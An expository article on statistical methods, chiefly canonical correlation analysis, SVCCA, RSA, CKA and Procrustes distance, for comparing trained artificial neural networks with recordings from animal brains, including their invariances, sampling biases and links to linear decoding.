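# Comparing artificial networks with animal neural recordings: canonical correlation analysis and representational geometry

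## How canonical correlation analysis matches two populations of neurons

Artificial neural networks can learn many of the tasks that neuroscientists set for animals, such as reaching for a target or recognising an object in a picture. Researchers can then compare activity in the trained network with recordings from the brain of an animal doing the same task. A close match makes the network a candidate model of the recorded part of the brain, though researchers dispute how strong a candidate. The comparison usually produces a single similarity score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between responses, centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares their similarities, and Procrustes distance compares their shapes. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the signals themselves, finding weighted sums of the recorded neurons that rise and fall together with weighted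 sums of the network's units. The score is the strength of those correlations.

### Two tables of activity

Neurons communicate in spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. An electrode array is a set of fine contacts that a surgeon implants in the brain. Each contact picks up spikes from nearby cells, and software sorts the spikes into separate neurons by the shape of the pulse. In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons that carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens after a spike. This method can cover more cells but blurs the timing of their spikes, because the glow outlasts the spike. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe both techniques as reaching hundreds of neurons at once, which is still a tiny sample of any region of the cortex.

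A neuron fires differently each time the animal sees the same picture or makes the same reach. Experimenters therefore repeat each condition many times, count the spikes in short time bins, average the counts over the repeats and usually smooth the result. This gives a trial-averaged firing rate, in spikes per second.

Each element of an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the element's activation, which researchers can read without measurement noise for every element in the network. For tasks that unfold over time, researchers usually choose a recurrent neural network (RNN), whose elements feed back on one another so that its state changes from moment to moment. Training adjusts the connection weights until the network's output is correct, without directly constraining what any single element does.

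No element of the network corresponds to a given neuron (both are called "units" here). Even two artificial networks of the same design don't match unit by unit. Barrett and his co-authors cite work in which networks that differed only in their random starting weights carried overlapping signals, although their individual units differed. Brain recordings add a further difficulty, since an electrode array placed a millimetre to the left would have sampled different neurons. A useful method therefore has to compare whole populations.

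Canonical correlation analysis starts from two response matrices, which are tables of activity with one row per stimulus or time point and one column per unit. Eight reach directions with 100 time points each would give 800 rows. Each row must represent the same stimulus or time point in both tables, so row 17 would be the same moment of the same reach. The columns don't have to correspond, so one table could have 90 neurons and the other 300 artificial units.

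Neurons in the same area tend to vary together, so most tables hold far fewer independent signals than columns. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these signals by taking the weighted sum of columns with the greatest variance, then the one with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A handful of these components often accounts for most of the variance. Some evidence suggests that this low dimensionality is a real feature of the brain rather than just a convenient statistical description. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadtler and co-workers in which animals controlled a device directly through their recorded neurons. When the experimenters changed the rule that turned activity into movement, the animals learned the new rule if it called for activity within the existing low-dimensional patterns, and failed to adapt otherwise.

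Averaging over repeats never removes all the noise, so even a perfect model would correlate with the recordings at less than 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. A common way to estimate it is to split the trials at random into two halves, average each half and correlate the two averages. If a neuron's halves correlate at 0.6, the standard correction for using only half the trials, $2r/(1+r)$, gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full average. A noiseless model with exactly the right responses would then correlate with the recording at $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87, so a model that scores 0.70 reaches about 80% of the ceiling. This calculation applies to a single neuron. The ceiling for a population score has to come from running the same population method on the two halves, with the same number of rows and dimensions.

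### Centring, whitening and singular values

Let $X$ be the response matrix of the recorded neurons, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and let $Y$ be the network's response matrix, with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. CCA takes three steps. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) describe them for comparing artificial networks in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*.

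First, centre the data: subtract from every column its own mean, so that a neuron's baseline rate drops out. The covariances within and between the tables are then

$$C_{xx} = \tfrac{1}{n}X^{T}X, \qquad C_{yy} = \tfrac{1}{n}Y^{T}Y, \qquad C_{xy} = \tfrac{1}{n}X^{T}Y.$$

The second step is to whiten each table by multiplying $X$ by $C_{xx}^{-1/2}$ and $Y$ by $C_{yy}^{-1/2}$. The new columns are weighted sums of the old ones. Each has variance 1, and no two columns of the same table are correlated. If the rows are plotted as points, whitening stretches and squeezes an ellipsoidal cloud into a ball.

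Third, take the cross-covariance of the whitened tables and find its singular values:

$$R = C_{xx}^{-1/2}\,C_{xy}\,C_{yy}^{-1/2} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots)\,V^{T}.$$

The numbers $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \ldots$ are the canonical correlations, and there are as many as the smaller table has columns. Projecting the whitened neural data onto any unit vector $u$ gives a signal of variance 1, as does projecting the whitened network data onto any unit vector $v$. The correlation between the two signals is therefore $u^{T}Rv$, and its largest possible value is the top singular value of $R$. The second singular value is the largest correlation possible when the new directions must be orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. Multiplying $u$ by $C_{xx}^{-1/2}$ gives the weights on the original neurons.

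CCA can find a signal that two systems share even when no single neuron carries it alone. Suppose $s$, $t$ and $r$ are uncorrelated signals of equal variance. One neuron fires as $s + t$ and another as $s - t$, while one network unit carries $s$ and another carries $r$. No neuron correlates with any unit at more than 0.71. But the sum of the two neurons' responses is $2s$, which matches the first unit perfectly. The canonical correlations are therefore 1 and 0, which means the two systems share one signal out of two.

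If the standard deviation of $t$ is instead 100 times that of $s$, each neuron's correlation with the first unit drops to 0.01, and $s$ makes up about 1/10,000 of the neural variance. The canonical correlations are still 1 and 0, but PCA applied to the same neurons would return $t$ first. *A biologically plausible neural network for multi-channel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Lipshutz, Bahroun and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this contrast with two clouds of points in the plane, where the directions of greatest variance and greatest shared correlation differ.

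### What the score ignores

A score is invariant to a change in the data if the change leaves the score the same. All the measures in this field are invariant to the order of the columns. CCA is also invariant to any invertible linear map of either table, so every canonical correlation stays the same if we rescale each neuron separately, rotate the whole population, or replace every neuron with a mixture of the others, as long as the mixing can be undone.

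The quickest proof is geometric. Each column of the table is a vector in a space with $n$ dimensions, one per row. The neurons together span a flat subspace, which contains every weighted sum of them, and the network's units span another. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show that the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between these two subspaces. An invertible linear map replaces the neurons with weighted sums that span the same subspace, so the angles and the canonical correlations don't change.

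Camille Jordan studied these angles in 1875, and Harold Hotelling turned them into a statistical method in 1936. The invariance is useful in one respect, because chance determines which neurons an electrode records, and a score that depended on the particular mixture would partly reflect that chance selection. Morcos and colleagues also argue that in artificial networks, each layer's activity typically passes through a linear map before later layers use it, so two layers that differ only by such a map pass on the same information.

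Whitening has a drawback, which the example of the hundredfold $t$ illustrates. It gives every direction the same variance, so a signal that dominates the population counts only as much as one that is barely detectable. In real recordings, the weakest directions are mostly noise. Two methods from machine learning were designed to address this problem.

### SVCCA and projection weighting

A 2015 study of reaching used CCA to compare a network with monkey motor cortex. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, later used it to compare artificial networks with one another. They were concerned that CCA does not show how many directions matter to a population. In their example, population A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly, but its other 150 carry useful signals that A lacks. CCA returns fifty correlations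 of 1 both for A with B and for A with C, although A captures all the useful dimensions of B and only a quarter of those of C.

SVCCA adds a step before CCA. It uses singular value decomposition, which is equivalent to PCA on centred data, to reduce each response matrix to the directions that together explain 99% of its variance. CCA then runs on the reduced matrices, and the score is the mean of the canonical correlations. In the example, the first step removes the weak noise from B and leaves C at its full size. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same task from different starting weights. The most active units in one network looked nothing like those in the other, but the leading SVCCA directions were nearly identical up to a sign. In a network trained to classify small images, the first 25 SVCCA directions of a 512-unit layer gave almost the same accuracy as the whole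 layer.

Only the CCA step of SVCCA is invariant to affine maps (linear maps plus a shift), although the paper describes the whole method that way. The reduction step is not, because rescaling the units separately changes which directions hold 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues see a slight drop in similarity across layers that only rescale. The reduction can also remove what the two systems share. With the hundredfold $t$, the 99% rule keeps $t$ and discards $s$, and the score falls from a perfect top correlation to zero. Whether discarding $s$ is a correction or an error depends on whether $s$ matters to the brain, which we can't determine from variance alone.

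Morcos and colleagues found a different fault, in how the correlations are averaged. A plain mean weights every surviving pair of directions equally, although networks rely on only some of a layer's dimensions. The team compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of it, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the drifting directions are noise unnecessary for the task, and that a plain mean usually understates similarity because it includes them.

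Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, is a weighted mean. Write $h_i$ for the $i$-th canonical signal on one side, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ for the activity of unit $j$ on that side. The weight of the $i$-th correlation is

$$\alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|,$$

with the weights scaled to sum to 1, and the score is $\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i$. A canonical signal that accounts for much of the units' activity counts for much. In a test on artificial data with 200 units and 2,000 data points, they mixed a known number of shared dimensions with weak unshared noise. The plain mean fell steeply as the noise dimensions took over, the projection-weighted mean barely moved, and SVCCA came out in between.

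The score is not symmetric because the weights come from only one of the two populations. This hardly matters when comparing two layers of similar networks, but it does when comparing a brain with a network. The score measures how much of the recorded activity the network matches if the weights come from the neurons, and how much of the network's activity the neurons match if the weights come from the network.

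CCA also has no standard score. Raghu and colleagues average the correlations, some authors average their squares, and others report only the top one or the top ten. If ten correlations are all 0.7, the first method gives a score of 0.7 and the second gives 0.49.

### Correlation from noise alone

CCA chooses $p$ weights on one side and $q$ on the other to make a correlation as large as possible. With few rows to constrain them, it will find a good match in anything. Statisticians know how good. Suppose the two tables hold independent random noise, and write $a = p/n$ and $b = q/n$. When $a + b$ is below 1 and the tables are large, the largest squared canonical correlation approaches

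$$\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{b(1-a)}\right)^2.$$

With 10 dimensions on each side and 100 samples, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, and the formula gives a squared correlation of 0.36. The top correlation is therefore about 0.6, even though the true value is zero. This is the limit for large tables, and smaller tables typically give slightly lower values. The finite-size approximation in Johnstone (2008), *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, gives a typical value nearer 0.55, with one data set in twenty above roughly 0.62.

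| Dimensions on the two sides | Samples | Largest correlation from noise, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 and 10 | 200 | 0.44 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 100 and 150 | 500 | 0.86 |
| 30 and 30 | 100 | 0.92 |

Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulate two data sets with 100 and 150 dimensions and 500 samples. They use the result to warn practitioners that large sample correlations in high dimensions do not imply that two data sets are related. Morcos and colleagues simulated 200 units with 2,000 data points, again a ratio of one to ten. By the same formula, the pure noise dimensions in their simulation would have reached correlations well above 0.5.

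With few enough samples, the inflation pushes some canonical correlations to 1, whatever the data. Two planes through the centre of a three-dimensional room must share at least a line, and the same counting applies in any number of dimensions. Subspaces of $p$ and $q$ dimensions in a space of $m$ dimensions share at least $p + q - m$ dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. Centring uses up one sample, so 100 samples leave 99 dimensions. With 60 units in each population, at least $60 + 60 - 99 = 21$ correlations equal 1.

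Averaging over all the correlations reduces the problem but does not remove it. For independent noise, the mean squared canonical correlation is $\max(p, q)/(n - 1)$, which is 0.10 for the ten-dimensional case and 0.61 for the 60-unit case.

The same problem has occurred in human brain imaging. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, a replication of an earlier study, related brain connectivity to clinical symptoms with about 1.3 subjects per variable. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but neither was statistically significant, and both fell to about zero on subjects left out of the fit. Part of the inflation came from first selecting 150 of some 30,000 connectivity measures because they correlated with the symptoms in the same subjects.

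Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, collected 100 canonical correlation analyses from 31 publications on brain imaging and behaviour. The number of samples per variable, counting the variables on both sides, explained most of the variation in the published correlations ($R^2 = 0.83$). A typical study had about 5 samples per variable, the same ratio as 100 samples for two sets of 10 dimensions. In their simulations, about 50 samples per variable were needed when the true correlation was 0.3. These studies were of people rather than single neurons, but sampling noise affects the analysis in the same way. True correlations between a neural recording and a good model may well be higher, which would reduce the number of samples needed.

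Recording too few neurons lowers the score, whereas having too few rows raises it. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, hold the set of stimuli fixed and vary how many neurons are recorded from a larger population. In a small sample, the main patterns of response across the stimuli differ from those of the full population, and the weaker patterns mix together. The measured similarity to a model is then too low, even if trial averaging has dealt with the noise in each neuron. They measure similarity as the average squared overlap between the top ten dimensions of each side, a form of SVCCA. They also offer a correction, which assumes that the variances of successive components fall off as a power law, and report that it recovers much of the lost similarity in recordings from primate visual cortex. A published score can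 thus be biased upward by too few rows and downward by too few neurons, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

### Smooth time series

In the formula above, $n$ is the number of independent samples. In a study of reaching, the rows are mostly successive moments, and a smoothed firing rate at one moment is nearly the same as it was ten milliseconds earlier. Sampling the same reach every millisecond instead of every ten would multiply the rows by ten but add almost no information. Bykhovskaya and Gorin say that the related test for independence still works when samples are uncorrelated but not fully independent, and that the requirement cannot be dropped altogether.

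A standard correction for a single pair of signals gives a feel for the size of the effect. Let each value in one series correlate with the value before it at $\phi_1$, and in the other series at $\phi_2$, with the correlation dying away geometrically at longer gaps. If the series are unrelated, their chance correlations scatter as widely as those of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \phi_1\phi_2}{1 + \phi_1\phi_2}$$

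independent samples. With both at 0.95, 100 time points are worth about 5. Carrying this over to CCA is only a rough guide, because different components of the activity change at different speeds. Still, an analysis with ten dimensions a side and 800 smooth time points may sit much closer to the bottom of the table above than its row count suggests.

### Four safeguards

*Reducing the dimensions.* Running PCA first lowers $p$ and $q$ directly. With 100 independent samples, going from 60 units a side to 10 components replaces the 21 forced correlations of 1 with a noise level of about 0.55. PCA is run on each table separately, so unlike the selection step in the depression study, it does not pick out components because they happen to match. Its weakness is that it can discard shared signal, as it did with $s$ in the earlier example. Helmer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which fewer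 dimensions need fewer samples, but discarding shared signal lowers the true correlation, which increases the number of samples needed. They advise against any fixed number of components.

Much of the overfitting comes from whitening, which rescales every direction to unit variance and so amplifies those with very little variance. A ridge penalty limits this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before the rescaling, replacing $C_{xx}$ with $C_{xx} + \lambda I$, and likewise for $C_{yy}$. This hardly affects high-variance directions but keeps low-variance ones from being inflated. The method also loses its full invariance, since rescaling a neuron now changes the result. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach those of partial least squares, which maximises covariance instead of correlation. Helmer and colleagues found that, with few samples, partial least squares weights lean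 toward the largest principal component, whether or not the two data sets share it.

Cross-validation finds the weights on part of the data and computes the correlation on the rest, so chance matches in the first part do not carry over. The resulting estimate tends to be too low, because weights fitted to few samples are inaccurate. In Helmer and colleagues' simulations, it was too low by about as much as the ordinary estimate was too high. The true correlation therefore lies between the two estimates, though the range is wide when data are scarce. The two estimates agreed at about 0.5 with 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, but still differed with roughly 1,000 people from the Human Connectome Project. For smooth time series, the held-out part must consist of whole conditions or whole trials, because a single held-out time point would be nearly identical to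 neighbours used in the fit.

A shuffled control estimates the score the method gives when the two tables are unrelated. It scrambles the rows of one table and repeats the entire analysis on many scrambled copies. Shuffling individual time points also destroys the data's smoothness, which gives the shuffled data far more effective samples than the real data and makes the chance level much too low. It is better to keep each time course whole and shuffle the condition labels, pairing, for example, the neurons' reach to the left with the network's reach to the right. This control preserves whatever all conditions share, such as a burst of activity at the start of every movement. A score above this chance level therefore shows that the network matches how the neurons' activity differs from one reach to another, beyond any shared start signal.

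## Measures that compare distances, similarities and shapes

CCA gives a faint signal as much weight as a dominant one, whereas most of the alternatives keep some information about signal strength. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort the field's measures into two families. CCA, linear regression and Procrustes distance fit a mapping from the units of one system to the units of the other. RSA and CKA instead represent each system as a table of relations between stimuli, with one row and one column per stimulus, and compare the two tables. In the formulas below, $X$ is again the neurons' response matrix and $Y$ the network's, both with $n$ rows and centred columns.

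### Representational similarity analysis

RSA first measures the distance between a population's responses to each pair of stimuli. For $n$ stimuli, these distances fill an $n \times n$ table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. The table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so 100 stimuli give 4,950 distinct distances. RSA then lists the distances above the diagonal for each system, in the same order, and correlates the two lists.

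A common choice of distance is one minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns, taken across units. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th row of $X$,

$$D^X_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j), \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = r\big(\mathrm{vec}\,D^X, \mathrm{vec}\,D^Y\big),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries above the diagonal. Under this distance, two stimuli that drive the same neurons in the same proportions are at distance zero, even if one drives them twice as hard. The distance also depends on the mean of each pattern across units, and rotating the population changes that mean. This form of RSA is therefore not invariant to rotation. Squared Euclidean distance, the sum over units of the squared difference in response, is.

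Noise makes Euclidean distances too large. If each neuron's noise has variance $\sigma^2$ on a single trial, averaging over $k$ trials leaves noise that adds $2p\sigma^2/k$ to every squared distance between patterns of $p$ neurons. A standard remedy is to split the trials in two, compute the difference between the responses to the two stimuli in each half, multiply the two differences neuron by neuron, and sum the products. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

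Researchers also choose how to compare the two lists. Many use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, treats RSA as a family of measures in which researchers choose one function to fill the tables and another to compare them.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA uses similarities in place of distances. Entry $(i,j)$ of the table $XX^T$ is the dot product of the responses to stimuli $i$ and $j$, which is large when both stimuli push the same neurons away from their mean rates in the same direction. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector:

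$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^T\,YY^T)}{\|XX^T\|_F\,\|YY^T\|_F} = \frac{\|X^TY\|_F^2}{\|X^TX\|_F\,\|Y^TY\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which made CKA popular for comparing networks. Its numerator is $n^2$ times the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron and every network unit. Comparing stimuli with stimuli therefore gives the same number as comparing units with units, so the two families of measures are more closely related than they appear.

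Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if either population's responses are rotated, reflected or all multiplied by one constant, but rescaling a single neuron changes it. A nonlinear version replaces the dot product with another similarity function, usually one that decreases with distance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that if this function decreases quickly, the score mostly reflects which stimuli are near neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found little difference between the two versions in most of their experiments.

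### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

The rows of a response matrix can also be plotted as a cloud of points, with one axis per unit. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud to fit the other:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^TQ = I}\|X - YQ\|_F.$$

The matrix $Q$ may rotate or reflect the cloud but not stretch it. If the systems have different numbers of units, researchers add columns of zeros to the smaller table or reduce both tables to the same number of principal components. The best rotation has a closed form, and Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, use it to write the distance in terms of covariances:

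$$\tfrac{1}{n}d^2 = \mathrm{tr}\,C_{xx} + \mathrm{tr}\,C_{yy} - 2\|C_{xy}\|_*, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\|C_{xy}\|_*}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C_{xx}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C_{yy}}}.$$

The trace is the total variance of a population, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The cosine runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike the raw distance, does not depend on the overall scale of the responses.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, built a family of measures around this idea. They wanted true metrics, which are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. One minus a similarity score can break this rule. If A and B are 45 degrees apart, B and C are 45 degrees apart, and A and C are 90 degrees apart, one minus the cosine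 gives distances of 0.29, 0.29 and 1, and 1 is more than the sum of the other two. The angle $\theta$ itself obeys the rule, because 45 plus 45 is 90. In recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, one minus the cosine produced violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of regions. In a large collection of artificial networks, about 10% of the sampled pairs had violations. Clustering algorithms can go wrong on such data, since two systems that are both close to a third may be far from each other.

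The family includes CCA at one end. Before fitting the rotation, Williams and colleagues partly whiten each table,

$$X_\alpha = X\big(\alpha I + (1-\alpha)\,C_{xx}^{-1/2}\big),$$

and likewise for $Y$. With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes and $\cos\theta$ is the Procrustes cosine. With $\alpha = 0$ the whitening is complete and $\cos\theta$ is the mean canonical correlation. Values in between act much like the ridge penalty on CCA. The strictest member of the family allows only a reordering of the units, so it requires neurons to match one to one.

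### Linear predictivity

The most direct comparison uses the network to predict the neurons. For each neuron, a linear regression finds the weighted sum of network units that best fits its responses to some of the stimuli. Researchers then use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to held-out stimuli, and often divide the result by the noise ceiling. Pooled over neurons, the fraction of variance that the fit explains is

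$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|X - YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2},$$

with $B$ taken from the fitting stimuli when the score uses held-out ones.

When a regression predicts neurons from network units, any invertible linear map of the units leaves the score unchanged because the regression can undo it. This no longer holds if the regression has a ridge penalty on its weights. For the neurons, the score is invariant only to rotation and overall scaling. Many studies instead score each neuron separately and average the scores, which makes the result invariant to rescaling individual neurons but not to rotating the neural population.

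The score also depends on which system is used to predict the other. Suppose the neurons carry $3a$ and $b$, and the network carries $3a$, $b$ and $3d$, where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are uncorrelated signals with variance 1. The network predicts 100% of the neurons' variance, but the neurons predict only 10/19, or 53%, of the network's. A network can therefore score 100% even when much of its activity has no counterpart in the recording.

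### One example, four scores

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be uncorrelated signals of variance 1. System $X$ has two units that carry $3a$ and $b$, so 90% of its variance comes from $a$. The table compares it with three other two-unit systems.

| System $Y$ | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine | Variance of $Y$ predicted from $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3c, b)$: shares the weak signal | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 10% |
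| $(3a, c)$: shares the strong signal | 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.9 | 90% |
| $(a, 3b)$: shares both, strengths swapped | 1 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 100% |

In the top row, the only nonzero covariance between the systems is the 1 that comes from $b$. CCA measures the fraction of signals that are shared, which is one out of two. The regression measures the fraction of variance explained, and $b$ accounts for 1/10 of the variance in $Y$. The Procrustes cosine is the shared covariance divided by the total variance, which is also 1/10. Linear CKA squares the covariances, so its value is $1^2/(9^2 + 1^2) = 1/82$.

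Kornblith and colleagues derive the general rule. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the time courses of the principal components of the two systems, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ the variances they carry. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

The mean squared canonical correlation is the same sum with every weight set to 1, divided by the number of units in the smaller system. SVCCA sets the weights to 1 for the components it keeps and 0 for the rest. With its usual 99% threshold, it keeps both signals in the top row and gives a score of 0.5, but a 90% threshold would discard $b$ and lower the score to 0.

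In the bottom row, the regression and the Procrustes cosine give different results. Each unit of $Y$ is a rescaled copy of a unit of $X$, so a regression fits it perfectly. But a rotation cannot shrink one axis and stretch the other, so the cosine reaches only 0.6.

All the scores in the table are correct, but they suit different questions. CCA and regression are better suited to testing whether the network contains the signals in the recording, while CKA and Procrustes distance are better suited to testing whether the same signals dominate both systems. But CKA can also depend on which neurons happen to be recorded. Suppose that, instead of one neuron that carries $b$, an electrode array picks up nine, and the network also has nine such units. Linear CKA for the top row rises from 0.012 to 0.5, although neither system carries a new signal and the nonzero canonical correlation is still 1.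 *Contravariance Theory* (2026) covers the general case, in which duplicating or rescaling units changes the weight of each direction in linear CKA.

### When units outnumber samples

Kornblith and colleagues' main objection to CCA rests on a short theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, and its responses to the stimuli are linearly independent. The units' response profiles then span the whole space of possible profiles. An invertible linear map can turn the responses of one such layer into those of any other of the same size, so a score that is invariant to all these maps must give both layers the same value when compared with the same recording. With 100 images and a layer of 4,000 units, every canonical correlation between the layer and a recording of 60 neurons is 1, whether the network is trained or random. An unpenalised regression from the layer to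 the neurons would also fit perfectly, which is one reason to score predictions on held-out stimuli.

Researchers who use CCA on neural recordings avoid the theorem by first reducing the number of dimensions. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, which compares trained networks with monkey recordings, keeps ten principal components per recording session before running CCA. With ten dimensions and hundreds of time points, the columns no longer span the whole space, so the theorem doesn't apply. As with SVCCA, the reduction means the measure is no longer fully invariant. Smooth time series also still contain far fewer independent samples than rows.

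Kornblith and colleagues also object to the invariance itself. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance, so scale affects what a network learns. They found that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, and argued that a measure should reflect this similarity. SVCCA failed their test of matching layers across such networks at every truncation threshold they tried. These results are good evidence that variance is informative in artificial networks, but weaker evidence about brains, where a downstream area could amplify a faint signal through strong synapses.

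### How the measures are related

In a 2024 paper, Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. The derivation is short. Write $K = XX^T$ for the similarity table. The squared Euclidean distance between two responses is

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

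The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column. Centring the table (subtracting the row and column means and adding back the overall mean) removes both terms and leaves $-2$ times the centred similarities. The factor of $-2$ cancels in the cosine between two such tables. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and a cosine comparison is therefore exactly linear CKA, and it also scores 1/82 for the top row of the example.

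Ordinary RSA omits the centring, which can matter a great deal. Take three stimuli and two systems of one unit each, with responses $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, -2, 1)$. The two response profiles are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances are 1, 4, 1 in one system and 9, 0, 9 in the other. The cosine between these two lists is 1/3, and their Pearson correlation is $-1$. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives a similar example and reports that no arrangement of three points in the plane brings the uncentred cosine below 1/3. The cosine is inflated because distances are never negative, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Williams does not settle whether centring is always desirable.

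Whitening connects CCA to these measures. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for systems with equal numbers of units, linear CKA between two whitened tables equals the mean squared canonical correlation. The equivalences hold only for these choices of distance, centring and average, so RSA with correlation distance and rank correlation is a different measure.

The variants may still agree fairly well on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares human brain scans across people and with vision and language models. When the researchers replaced Pearson with Spearman correlation in RSA, the brain regions' new alignment scores correlated with the original ones at 0.99, and when they replaced RSA with CKA, the correlation was 0.91. CKA raised the scores of a region on the side of the brain, towards the back, and lowered those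 of the early visual areas. The researchers attribute this to CKA's sensitivity to the dominant dimensions.

### What a score implies about decoding

A decoder is a rule that reconstructs some quantity from neural activity. For the brain to use the activity of a population of neurons, downstream neurons must in effect decode it. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA both measure how well linear decoders of two systems agree, averaged over many decoding tasks.

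Let $z$ be a target with one value per stimulus, such as the size of the object in each picture. The decoder's output is $Xw$, a weighted sum of the neurons, and the best weights maximise

$$\tfrac{1}{n}z^TXw - \tfrac{1}{2}w^TGw.$$

The first term rewards an output that matches the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix $G$ determines what it penalizes. The best output is $K_Xz$, where $K_X = \tfrac{1}{n}XG^{-1}X^T$. Harvey and colleagues do the same for $Y$ and take the dot product of the two outputs. This dot product equals $\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)$ when averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

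If the penalty is on large weights ($G = I$), this average becomes linear CKA after normalisation. If it is on large outputs ($G = C_{xx}$ for the neurons and $C_{yy}$ for the network), the average becomes the mean squared canonical correlation, provided the systems have equal numbers of units. In the example $X = (3a, b)$, a decoder with penalised weights reproduces $a$ nine times as strongly as $b$. Its average agreement with a decoder of $(3c, b)$ is low because the strong signals, $a$ and $c$, are unrelated. When only large outputs are penalised, the decoder reproduces both signals at full strength. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore involves an assumption about whether strong synapses take up a lot of the brain's resources.

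Procrustes distance is stricter than the average difference between decoders. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised systems is small, their decoders must give similar outputs on average. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in a few dimensions. They count dimensions with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table. For a single system, the ratio is 1 if one direction holds all the variance and $p$ if $p$ directions share it equally. System $X$ in the example has a participation ratio of 100/82, or about 1.2.

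These results give the scores a concrete but limited meaning. The average covers every possible labelling of the stimuli, and nearly all of these labellings are useless to an animal. Two systems could agree well on average and still disagree about the one variable the animal needs. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing decoders for a specific target when there is a hypothesis about what the area does. Even then, showing that a linear decoder can extract a quantity does not show that the brain uses it.

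### Too few stimuli

All of these scores are estimates from a sample of stimuli and a sample of neurons. For CKA, too few stimuli push the score up. Take two tables of independent random numbers with $n$ stimuli and with $p$ and $q$ units. When all three numbers are large, ordinary linear CKA is close to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + n/p)(1 + n/q)}}.$$

With 100 stimuli and 100 units on each side, this value is 0.5, and with 1,000 units it is 0.91. It rises because of the diagonals of the similarity tables. The dot product of a response with itself is a sum of squares, so it is always large, whereas the terms in a dot product between different random responses mostly cancel. With many units, both tables are therefore nearly diagonal, and their diagonals match.

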